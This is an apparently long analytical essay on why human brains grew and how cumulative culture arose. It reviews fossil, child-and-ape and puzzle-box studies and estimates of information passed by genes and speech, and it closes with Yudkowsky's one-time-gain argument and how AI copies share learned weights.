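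*Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, is a better test of what size alone can do. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that it had a brain of about 430 ml, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's, yet made sophisticated stone tools. If it did make those tools, a well-organised small brain could do things that no chimpanzee does. The species also shows that the benefits of a larger brain did not always outweigh the drawbacks, even in our own genus.

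### What doubling the brain would bring

Patel asked Shulman why humans had not become cleverer still. Shulman replied that the benefits and drawbacks of more intelligence have been closely balanced, and estimated the effect of doubling brain size. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10 percent of the average, and brain-scan studies find a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability. Shulman counts a doubling as eight standard deviations, but it is ten, because a doubling adds 100 percent and each standard deviation is 10 percent.

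| Step | Shulman's estimate | With the correct number of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling, in standard deviations of brain size | 8 | 10 |
| Correlation with ability | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| Gain in ability, in standard deviations | 2 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Gain in IQ points | 30 | 38 to 45 |

The brain uses 20 of every 100 units of energy a person consumes. A larger brain would use 40, so if the rest of the body used as much as before, the person would need 20 percent more food. Shulman compares this with the finding that greater ability raises income today by "only one or two percent", and concludes that the benefit is too small to justify the extra food.

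He does not specify how much extra ability produces the one or two percent gain in income, and the conclusion depends on it. If the gain comes from the whole doubling, it is far too small to justify 20 percent more food. If it comes from a single IQ point, then 38 to 45 points would multiply income by between 1.5 and 2.4, which seems to easily justify the extra food. In either case, modern income is a poor proxy for how many of a forager's children survive, so the comparison cannot show whether a larger brain would have been worth it.

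The gain in ability is also uncertain, because childhood nutrition or illness may explain part of the correlation. In a discussion of the same subject with Yudkowsky, Shulman cited a genetic correlation of 0.24, which means that most of the genetic influences on ability are unrelated to brain size. No one has ever had a brain ten standard deviations above average, so the estimate extends a straight line far beyond any data.

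The line fails badly when extended down to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain, at 405 ml, is about seven human standard deviations below today's human average of 1,330 ml, so the line predicts an IQ of about 70 to 74. People with such scores talk and learn from what others tell them, and chimpanzees do neither. The modest correlation among living people is therefore not good evidence of low returns to brain size across species. Either brain size matters much more over a wide range than it does among people, or something besides size changed as well.

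### Models of what drove the growth

González-Forero has tried to work out which conditions would produce brains of the size actually observed. In his model, a female divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which bring in more food. She may get food alone, by cooperating, or by competing individually or in a group.

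A 2018 version of the model came closest to human brain and body sizes when 60 percent of the challenges involved working alone against the environment, 30 percent cooperation and 10 percent competition between groups. Cooperation made brains smaller because individuals could rely on one another's skills. Competition between individuals started an arms race in brain size, but the energy that brain tissue needs kept brains from settling at human size.

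Even in a hard environment, human-sized brains evolved in the model only if someone who already had many skills could still get noticeably more food by learning another. When the benefit of further skills levelled off quickly, brains stayed smaller. González-Forero suggests that culture could keep the benefit high, since a skilled person in a knowledgeable group always has more to learn, but the model does not include culture. On this account, brains did not grow sooner because further learning brought in too little extra food to make up for the energy a larger brain uses.

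The 2024 version adds the claim that selection never favoured larger brains directly, and that brains grew because the same patterns of development also produced more mature egg follicles later in life. This result follows largely from how the model defines fitness. The model assumes a constant death rate and makes fertility depend only on the follicles, so any help a brain gives, such as getting the food that follicles need, counts as indirect. The result therefore does not show that intelligence brought no benefit.

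The match to human brain size is also weaker evidence than it looks, because González-Forero chose the 60, 30 and 10 percent to produce it. The model does less well on changes over time, which are a better test. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that the model's *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained species that lived before Neanderthals, reaches full brain size within about 1.1 million years of starting from a small-brained ancestor. Skulls that size do not appear until about 600,000 years ago, more than a million years later than the model implies.

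### What the fossils show about timing

*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds that australopiths had brains of the size expected for primates of their weight, and that the steep rise began with *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago. Püschel and colleagues used 285 skulls to study how brain size changed after that. Since the dates, body weights and family tree are uncertain, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data. Growth sped up in later species, most of all in Neanderthals. The differences between species are evidence against one steady pressure acting on them all.

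*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found an acceleration. Püschel and colleagues think it fits a feedback loop between brains and culture, language or social life. Key agrees that diet and ecology alone cannot explain the growth. If brains had been approaching fixed limits, their growth should have slowed. Something must have kept reducing the burden of a larger brain or increasing its benefit. Skulls cannot show which, because brain size in the formula depends only on the ratio of burden to benefit.

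Neanderthals show that hominins could sustain brains larger than today's average. Skulls from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 400,000 years old, average 1,241 ml. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give 1,600 to 1,700 ml for several Neanderthals who lived less than 100,000 years ago, at least a fifth more than today's average. These Neanderthals survived birth and found enough food in harsh places, including Ice Age Europe. In the model, Neanderthals evolve larger brains than ours because they solve more of their problems alone, though nobody has evidence of how they actually spent their time.

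### Have human brains shrunk?

The fall in brain size of about 11 percent since the Ice Age that Tattersall and colleagues report may not be real. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a sharp decrease to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people needed less brainpower once they could share knowledge and decisions in large societies. The next year, Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no such decrease. Old skulls are few and come from scattered places, while the recent sample is huge. A different mix of men and women can also shift the average, because men's brains are larger.

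If brains did shrink, large brains may have become harder to sustain or less useful. Farmers often ate worse food than foragers and caught more diseases, so their bodies may have had more trouble supporting a large brain. They could also rely on specialists, which may have made individual skill less valuable.

Shulman also mentions that harmful mutations may have made brains work less well, even if their size stayed the same. New ones arise in every generation, and the more a mutation reduces fitness, the faster selection removes it. If resistance to malaria saved more lives than slightly better thinking did, selection would have first removed the mutations that weakened resistance and left more of those that harmed the brain.

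Even if Villmoare and Grabowski are right, brains stopped growing just as people began to build up knowledge faster than ever. If more knowledge favoured larger brains, and larger brains led to more knowledge, brain growth should have sped up at that point. Either the disadvantages of a still larger brain had come to outweigh the benefits, or people with ordinary-sized brains could already learn as much as a lifetime allowed.

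## What humans can do without inherited knowledge

Measuring how much of the human lead over apes comes from individual intelligence would require raising people without inherited knowledge and comparing them with apes. This would be unethical, and the results would be hard to interpret. In 1970, social workers in Los Angeles discovered a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her almost completely isolated. She later learned many words but never normal grammar. Isolation had deprived her of affection and exercise as well as culture, so her difficulties don't show what a healthy mind could do without culture. In the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one commenter argues that a child who grows up without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee, so the two species must have virtually the same individual intelligence. But a fair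 comparison would be with a chimpanzee raised in the same isolation, which would be damaged too.

Healthy adults have learned too much from others to show what people can do without inherited knowledge. Even on an unfamiliar puzzle, they can draw on number words, experience with buttons and levers, and years of practice at solving puzzles set by other people. Psychologists therefore often test young children, who have had less time to learn from others. But these tests may miss abilities that develop later.

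### Young children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two explanations of human intelligence. The first is that people simply have more general intelligence, in which case young children should beat apes by about the same margin at everything. The second, which the researchers call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that people evolved special skills for learning from others. In that case, young children should be ahead mainly in dealing with other people, and should pull ahead elsewhere only after years of using those skills.

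They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. These are the overall scores, with a few of the individual tasks:

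| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding hints about a hidden reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Pointing to a cup to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

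The averages support the cultural intelligence hypothesis, but they depend heavily on two short tasks. The children's 38-point lead on the social tasks falls to about 20 without the demonstration task, which had only three trials. The tie on the physical tasks depends on the stick task, a single trial that most children failed. Without it, the children would lead the chimpanzees by about 73 percent to 67.

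The children also did better on the other three tests of cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues allow that what sets humans apart may be a general ability to understand hidden causes, including the thoughts behind other people's actions. That would be closer to Pinker's view that people succeed by reasoning about how things work.

The equal physical scores also don't show that adults without culture would be no better than chimpanzees at such tasks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Culture would account for some of their later progress, but brain growth could account for some too. The children had also been talking for about a year, so they already had some culture.

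The tasks may also be poor at detecting differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If a chimpanzee scores about the same as a baboon, a tie between a chimpanzee and a child is weak evidence that their minds are similar.

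Some critics think captive apes don't represent wild ones well. The children in this experiment also interacted with their own species, whereas the apes had to learn from humans. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that this mattered. The apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, so nervousness is unlikely to explain their low scores. But the researchers also note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. People have bred dogs to live with them, so some of these tasks may measure how well an animal reads humans rather than how well it learns from its own kind.

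### A puzzle box with three stages

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which groups of apes, monkeys or children worked together on a puzzle box. Pushing a door aside gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and gave a better one, and turning a dial gave the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for the apes and monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

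Fifteen of the 35 three- and four-year-old children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchin monkeys did. The researchers also trained one female in each of four more groups of chimpanzees to work the whole box, but the others in her group learned little from her.

The children behaved quite differently from the animals. They taught one another 23 times, for example by telling another child which button to push, and gave away stickers they had won 215 times. They also copied one another more than the animals did. All 15 children who finished had received at least one of these kinds of help, and none of the 11 who received no help finished. The researchers found little evidence for other explanations, such as dominant animals keeping the rest away or the animals being content with carrot. They concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity make cumulative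 culture possible.

The experiment did not include children working alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each.

| Who tried the box | Time available | Reached the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 35 children, in groups | 2.5 hours per group | 15 (43%) |
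| 35 children, alone | 20 minutes each | 9 (26%) |
| 33 chimpanzees, in groups | 30 hours per group | 1 (3%) |
| About 20 capuchins, in one group | 53 hours | 0 |

The difference between 15 and 9 is small enough to be chance. Being in a group did help children get started, since 27 of those in groups solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 of those alone. Reindl and colleagues suggest that the presence of other children may simply have made them more eager to try.

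A quarter of the children, working alone, solved in 20 minutes what almost no chimpanzee solved in 30 hours, even though the chimpanzees could watch each other. The original experiment seemed to show the importance of social learning, but this comparison suggests that children are also much better at solving problems on their own. However, the children who worked alone still had a good deal of inherited knowledge. British children grow up with toys that have buttons and dials, and the experimenter had told them that the box held three kinds of stickers.

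Motivation may also matter. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asks whether the children would have been so easy-going if working for candy. Chimpanzees are also slow to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a reward and then saw a better one. Few switched until the researchers made the old way much harder. Most then did, and many later combined parts of what they had learned. In a similar test of 167 American children aged three to five, most switched without this pressure (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022, *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*). Part of the human advantage may therefore be a willingness to drop old habits, which would help someone working alone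 as well as someone copying others.

Dean and colleagues answer the objection about captivity by noting that long studies of wild chimpanzees and capuchins have not found clear cases of cumulative culture either. The primatologist Christophe Boesch disagrees. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes his argument that chimpanzees in some places have added steps to more widespread techniques, such as those for cracking nuts and getting honey from underground nests. But nobody saw them add these steps, so Boesch infers the history from differences between groups living today.

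### Is cumulative culture unique to humans?

Two experiments published in 2024 showed that animals can learn from others something they had failed to invent. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push one tab out of the way before they could push another and reach sugar water. Bees without a teacher never opened it in up to 24 days. The researchers trained a few bees by adding a temporary reward after the first step. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from a trained one, without getting that extra reward.

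Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues worked with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pull out a drawer, hold it open, put a ball in it and push it shut. None figured this out in three months, although they had everything they needed. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

These results weaken the claim that only humans can copy what they could not invent. They don't show that bees or chimpanzees have cumulative culture, because humans came up with the solutions in both cases. The chimpanzees failed for three months, but one might still have found the answer with more time.

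Whether any animal has cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. Some researchers require only that a skill improve as it passes from one animal to another. Reindl and colleagues mention Japanese macaques that seem to have become more efficient at washing food over 60 years, and pigeons whose flying routes came closer to the best one. The stricter definition used here also requires that the skill go beyond what an individual could invent. Humans are still the only clear case by that standard.

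Stricter laboratory tests of cumulative culture are hard to pass, however. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that young children given a construction task did not produce anything beyond what a child could manage alone. Humans have cumulative culture despite this result, so chimpanzees that fail a short test may also be capable of more than they show in it.

Thomas Morgan, who had run the toolmaking experiment on teaching and speech, and the biologist Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is special because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. Their examples of accumulation in other species include leafcutter ants. A young queen takes some of her mother's fungus when she leaves to found a colony, and over millions of years the fungus has diverged from its wild relatives. But the ants only ever inherit better fungus. Likewise, the pigeons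 can't improve further once they reach the best route. People can combine what they know with no obvious limit, as when pottery kilns led to metalworking, and metalworking to engines.

This proposal explains more of human success, since a species could improve one skill forever without reaching the Moon. It also gives individual minds a larger role. Morgan and Feldman suggest that culture is open-ended because people can plan long sequences of actions in which each step contains smaller steps. Someone who can do this can both invent a complicated procedure and follow another person's. The proposal's weakness is that nobody can directly observe a limit on what a culture can produce. We infer that chimpanzee culture is limited because it has produced so little so far, but an observer two million years ago might have inferred the same about our ancestors.

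### When tools became too complex to reinvent

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date the start of cumulative culture by counting the steps in each way of making stone tools. For comparison, they used tools made by other primates, stones that beginners had flaked in experiments, and stones flaked at random. These took one to six steps, according to *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024).

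| Period | Steps per technique |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago. Before 1.8 million years ago, no technique needed more steps than a beginner or another primate could manage. But the beginners were modern people who had seen sharp tools all their lives. In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and Archer (2021) found that untrained chimpanzees neither made flakes nor used them. Simple flakes may therefore have been hard for an early hominin to invent, even though they take few steps to make.

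*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the dates of Oldowan sites in Africa and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill of making stone tools. We would expect this continuity if each generation taught the next, but also if flakes were so easy to discover that toolmakers kept reinventing them.

In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d’Errico (2025) estimated the simplest form of teaching or observation that would have kept each of 103 cultural traits going. Nearly all the traits date from the Palaeolithic, the Old Stone Age, and they range from stone hammers to poisons, burials and eyed needles. Colagè and d’Errico based their estimates on experiments, studies of living societies and the opinions of specialists.

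In one reconstruction, early hominins learned mostly by watching from close by. From about 2 million to 400,000 years ago, the main method was to watch someone who deliberately made the action easier to follow, for instance by slowing it down. Explanation alongside a demonstration became the main method between about 400,000 and 200,000 years ago. Explanation without demonstration became common after about 75,000 years ago, as did skills that people had to learn in separate parts.

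Colagè and d'Errico found no abrupt change at any point, and they think this counts against a single biological change as the origin of modern thinking. Nobody can observe how people taught 400,000 years ago, so the scores are modern judgements of how hard each skill would be to pass on. The researchers changed about 12 percent of them in response to specialists' comments. The order of events is probably more reliable than the dates, and it agrees with the evidence from stone tools that people came to depend more on one another's knowledge over time.

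The first long spell of brain growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago, came well before Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture. If they are right, the loop between brains and accumulated knowledge can't have started that growth. Simple skills that each generation copied, better food, or better reasoning by individuals might have helped. The loop fits the second spell much better, because that spell began about 700,000 years ago, close to when tools became much more complex.

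### Stranded explorers

To illustrate how much people depend on inherited knowledge, Henrich describes European explorers who got into trouble in places where local people lived well. In 1848, 105 men of John Franklin's Arctic expedition abandoned their ships in the ice near King William Island. All of them died, in a region where the Inuit had lived for centuries by hunting seals and building snow houses. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after living largely on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

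These men were intelligent adults with strong reasons to think hard, but they could not work out in months what local people had learned over many generations. This is good evidence that people need inherited knowledge to live in such places. We can learn little from it about how people compare with apes, since a chimpanzee on King William Island would have died much sooner.

The cases also don't show what people can do without culture, because Franklin's men had plenty of inherited knowledge, though it was about sailing ships and tinned food. They were also hungry and ill, and there were far too many of them to live off the land in one place. A lone castaway in an easier climate could do better. The Scottish sailor Alexander Selkirk lived alone on a Pacific island for over four years from 1704, though he had a gun and tools, and earlier sailors had left goats there.

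The explorers' deaths also don't show that individual reasoning contributed little to Inuit technology. Somebody had to notice that a snow house is warm, and somebody else had to improve the entrance. Each may have needed only a small insight, but humans could still have such insights more often than apes do.

### Better innovators or better learners?

Gabora and Smith (2018) propose in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* that changes in individual thought came before cultural evolution. They think that about two million years ago, larger brains began to store memories in more detail, which let one memory call up another. Someone who had been pricked by a thorn might connect its sharp point with hunting and think of a pointed weapon. Much later, they suggest, people became able to switch between loose, imaginative thinking and careful reasoning. In a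 computer simulation, groups of agents that could chain ideas and switch in this way found better and more varied actions. The agents also copied one another, so the result shows that better invention makes culture more productive, but it doesn't show that better invention evolved first.

The alternative is that selection first favoured learning from others, and that this made people better at solving problems alone. Attention and self-control, for example, help with both. Orangutans provide some support for this. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals from two species and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. Zoos gave both species similar conditions, so the difference is probably inherited. But the two species differ in other ways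 too, and two species are too few to establish that social learning was the cause.

The experiments with children and apes can't show which account is right, because both accounts predict that humans today will be better than apes at inventing and at copying. Stone tools provide some evidence for each. Brains began growing before tools became hard to reinvent, which is easier to explain if individuals were becoming better problem-solvers. But a species of increasingly good inventors should have produced more inventions than the Oldowan record contains.

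Archaeological evidence could show whether hominins first became better at learning from each other or at inventing. Suppose toolmakers in one region always struck flakes in a certain order for thousands of years, while their neighbours used a different order that worked equally well. Independent inventors would have no reason to agree on such an arbitrary detail, so the pattern would be strong evidence of close copying. If habits like this appeared before brains began to grow, the case that learning improved first would be much stronger. An early record of many different inventions that soon disappeared would instead suggest that hominins became good at inventing before they could reliably keep what they invented. Herrmann and colleagues report few signs of elaborate cultural differences between the groups of *Homo erectus* that lived between two million and one million years ago. This is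 some evidence against early close copying, although simple flakes leave little room for local habits to show.

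## How fast knowledge passes between minds, and whether language was a one-time gain

People pass information to their children through genes, as every animal does, and through teaching, which language made much more productive. Researchers have estimated the speed of both in bits, which allows a rough comparison.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of *n* equally likely ones takes log₂ *n* bits, so 20 good questions can identify one item among about a million. Eight bits make a byte, which is enough to store one letter in a computer file.

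### How much selection adds to the genes

Natural selection adds information to a species by favouring some genes over others. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, imagines parents who have 16 children. If the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 replace their parents. Cutting 16 to two takes three halvings, or three bits of selection. Mammals have fewer young, and Yudkowsky estimates about one bit per generation for them, though later simulations cast doubt on the limit he derives from this estimate.

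The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, had reached a lower figure. Kimura showed that information builds up in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. If *L* is that loss, the gain in bits per generation is

*L / ln 2*

Kimura estimated *L* at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, selection has added about 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago.

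In 1995 Robert Worden also concluded that the limit is usually a small fraction of a bit per generation. The physicist David MacKay then found a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. Sex shuffles the parents' genes, so some children inherit many more good ones than others do, and selection can favour many genes at once. In MacKay's model, the number of bits a species gains per generation is roughly the square root of the number of sites in its genome, so a species with 10,000 sites would gain around 100 bits. Without sex, the gain is at most about one bit. Worden objected that MacKay had assumed each good gene adds the same amount to fitness whatever other genes the animal has. Genes often help only in combination. For example, sharper claws do little for an animal too weak to use them.

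Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, found another reason why the early limits were so low. Kimura and Worden had left chance out of their calculations, which in effect assumes strong selection. If selection is so strong that only carriers of one new gene breed, the gene takes over in a single generation, but most of that selection only makes it spread faster, which adds no information to the genome. Weak selection on many genes wastes much less, because it only shifts each gene's odds of spreading. The limit can then be higher by a factor as large as the population size. For 10,000 people and a modest amount of selection, the formula allows 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues think humans probably didn't reach this limit, since some selection was strong and some of it probably reversed earlier gains.

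Over the 240,000 generations of the first jump, Kimura's rate adds up to about 9 kilobytes, or a few pages of plain text, and the 600-bit rate to 18 megabytes. With a range that wide, nobody can use these limits to estimate how much selection changed the brain.

### How fast people talk and act

For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They used large collections of writing to work out how much information a syllable carries in each language, measured by how hard it is to predict from the syllable before it in the same word. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits on average and a Vietnamese one 8.0. Eight bits is equivalent to a choice among 256 syllables (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). People speak faster in languages whose syllables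 carry less information, so all 17 languages convey fairly close to 39 bits a second.

That figure leaves out pauses and ignores how well listeners can predict one word from another. After "once upon a", hardly anyone needs to hear "time". When people can use all the context, English carries only about one bit per letter. A lecturer speaking 160 words a minute, at five letters a word, therefore conveys about 13 bits a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses this calculation as one of many examples in which people take in or produce about 10 bits a second, although their eyes and other senses gather about a billion bits a second. A fast typist also manages 10. One champion solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded after studying it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so that comes to 12 bits a second.

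*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits a second contested. The figure depends heavily on what is counted. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. It leaves out the extra force when a typist hits a key slightly harder, because the text stays the same, and it leaves out the work of sitting upright. Zheng and Meister themselves list higher rates for some tasks, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

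People may also learn a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but learning that lines fall within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 takes only about two bits. This answer is good for simple visual features but less convincing for faces, accents or riding a bicycle, which people learn in detail and can hardly describe.

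### What a childhood of listening could carry

If a child hears two hours of speech a day until age 18, the total is about 47 million seconds. The table compares this speech with what selection could add to the genes in the same generation.

| Source | Bits per generation |
|---|---|
| Genes, Kimura's rate | 0.29 |
| Genes, 600-bit case | 600 |
| Listening, at 13 bits a second | 615 million |
| Listening, at 39 bits a second | 1.8 billion |

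Even the lowest figure for listening is a million times the highest for genes. But the two are not directly comparable, because the genetic figures count only information new to the species, while nearly everything a child hears is already known to someone else. A child also inherits the whole genome at conception, and Zheng and Meister put its capacity at up to 6 billion bits, more than the child will hear by 18. Speech therefore does not carry an especially large amount of information. Its advantage is that people can change what they pass on within a day, whereas genes change only as some families leave more descendants than others.

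A fairer comparison is between new knowledge and new genetic information. If one bit in a million of what children hear were new, useful and remembered, each child would gain between 600 and 1,800 bits, still at least as much as the most generous genetic limit. Different children can also learn different things, while the genetic limit applies to the whole population. So culture very probably adds information faster, though nobody has measured by how much.

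Bits are a poor measure of useful knowledge. A string of random digits carries more bits than a recipe of the same length because nobody can predict it. Children hear the same stories and instructions many times, forget much of what they hear, and learn some things that are false. But a single bit, such as whether a root needs soaking before anyone eats it, can save a life. People also learn by watching, and learners in the toolmaking experiments did nearly as well with gestures as with speech.

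### The argument over one-time gains

If language made knowledge build up so much faster, much of the human lead over chimpanzees may come from a one-time gain. Yudkowsky sets out this objection to his own view as a series of arguments and replies. One argument is that the Moon landing cannot show how much better one human brain is, because humans also outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, and any credit given to numbers and writing reduces the share due to brains.

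One reply is that brainpower and shared knowledge depend on each other. Chimpanzees would probably never understand algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, and no single person discovered how to use electricity. If the ability to accumulate knowledge was the decisive change, a smarter AI would not get the same benefit again.

Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, rather than 99 percent. We have to put what we know into words, and the listener has to reconstruct it. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could read one another's minds would accumulate knowledge far better than we do.

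This still doesn't settle the matter, because the first 1 percent might have brought most of the benefit. In Yudkowsky's example, a thousand people who share a little knowledge beat a hundred million who share none, but a hundred million who share a little beat a thousand who share everything.

A simple model, not taken from the paper, reproduces this. Suppose that each of *N* people discovers one thing, all of them different, and can use a share *s* of what everyone else discovered. Each person then has

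*1 + s·(N − 1)*

discoveries to work with. In a population of 100 million, sharing 1 percent instead of nothing multiplies this by a million, and sharing 99 percent instead of 1 multiplies it by only 99 more.

The result is quite different if the problem is keeping knowledge over time. If each generation makes one discovery and keeps a share *r* of all earlier ones, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *r*).

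| Share passed on | Discoveries pooled among 100 million people | Discoveries kept over many generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 million | 1.01 |
| 50% | 50 million | 2 |
| 90% | 90 million | 10 |
| 99% | 99 million | 100 |

The first small improvement in communication matters most for pooling discoveries, while the last improvements matter most for preserving them, much as learners in the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues had to keep nearly everything their teachers knew. Accumulating knowledge takes both. To judge whether language was a one-time gain, we would therefore need to know not only that humans crossed a threshold, but also whether progress now suffers more from ideas that never reach the right person or from knowledge that gets lost.

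Yudkowsky considers a similar argument about abstract thought. People can grasp the number 37, while chimpanzees apparently can't. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky finds this weaker than the argument from communication, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could carry out by hand every step of a program simulating von Neumann and still not understand linear algebra. People can understand every future technology anyone has proposed, but that doesn't show they could understand every possible one, because nobody would have proposed a technology that people couldn't understand.

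He himself thinks that every gain is a one-time gain in some sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and he sees no reason for such gains to run out with us. He is willing to believe that hominins crossed important thresholds but doubts that a species as young as ours is already far beyond them. He also admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim of this kind. A more specific test is what happened when communication improved again, long after language arose.

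### What printing added

Yudkowsky mentions printing as a problem for the threshold argument. If speech had already brought most of the benefit, it is odd that the printing press seems to have brought so much more. He offers no evidence that printing had this large an effect.

Economists had found no sign of printing's effects in national income figures, so Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) compared European cities. Cities that had a press by 1500 had not previously been growing faster than similar cities without one, but they grew about 60 percent faster over the next century.

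But printers could choose where to work, and may have picked cities with good prospects. Dittmar therefore compared cities by their distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had built his press. The first printers learned the trade there and kept its details secret, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses earlier for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Cities closer to Mainz grew faster after 1500, but not before.

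This is much better evidence than a simple correlation, but it has weaknesses. The Reformation also began in Germany, and it changed schools, trade and politics in many of the same cities. Printing helped the Reformation spread, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from useful knowledge. Cities grew mainly by attracting people from elsewhere, so a press could have drawn merchants and craftsmen away from other towns without making Europe as a whole more productive. Incomes in Britain and Sweden showed almost no lasting growth until about two centuries later.

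The effect is also smaller than it may sound. If a city without a press grew by 30 percent over the century, a similar city with one would have grown by 48 percent and ended up about 14 percent larger. This suggests that better communication still brings gains once people can talk, but it is also consistent with those gains being much smaller than the gains from language, at least for the first hundred years. Printing may have mattered more in the long run, because the open criticism and shared measurements that Mokyr and Strevens emphasise would have been hard to sustain with handwritten copies.

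### Kasparov against the World

Even with printing and the internet, groups lose a lot when their members can communicate only through language. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a chess game that Garry Kasparov played online in 1999 against a team open to anyone. More than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars suggested moves, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move, with the majority deciding. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

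The team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, so discussion clearly helped, but about 5,000 people still lost to one. A player who had studied a position carefully had to describe the analysis in words, and the others had to work through it again. Nobody could copy that player's understanding into a hundred other minds and have each examine a different continuation.

Yudkowsky later added a note saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game. Kasparov could therefore use the team's ideas as well as his own, while the team could not see his. Yudkowsky accepted that this substantially weakens the evidence. Voting is also a crude way of combining opinions, and most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov, so adding more of them may have helped little however well they communicated. The game is a useful illustration of what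 is lost when people share ideas by talking, but we can't use it to measure the loss.

### Copies that share what they learn

AI systems can sometimes avoid this loss. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. In talks since 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has often pointed out that a sentence carries only about 100 bits, while identical copies of a large network can exchange changes to a trillion weights. It is as if 10,000 people each studied a different subject and all of them then knew all the subjects.

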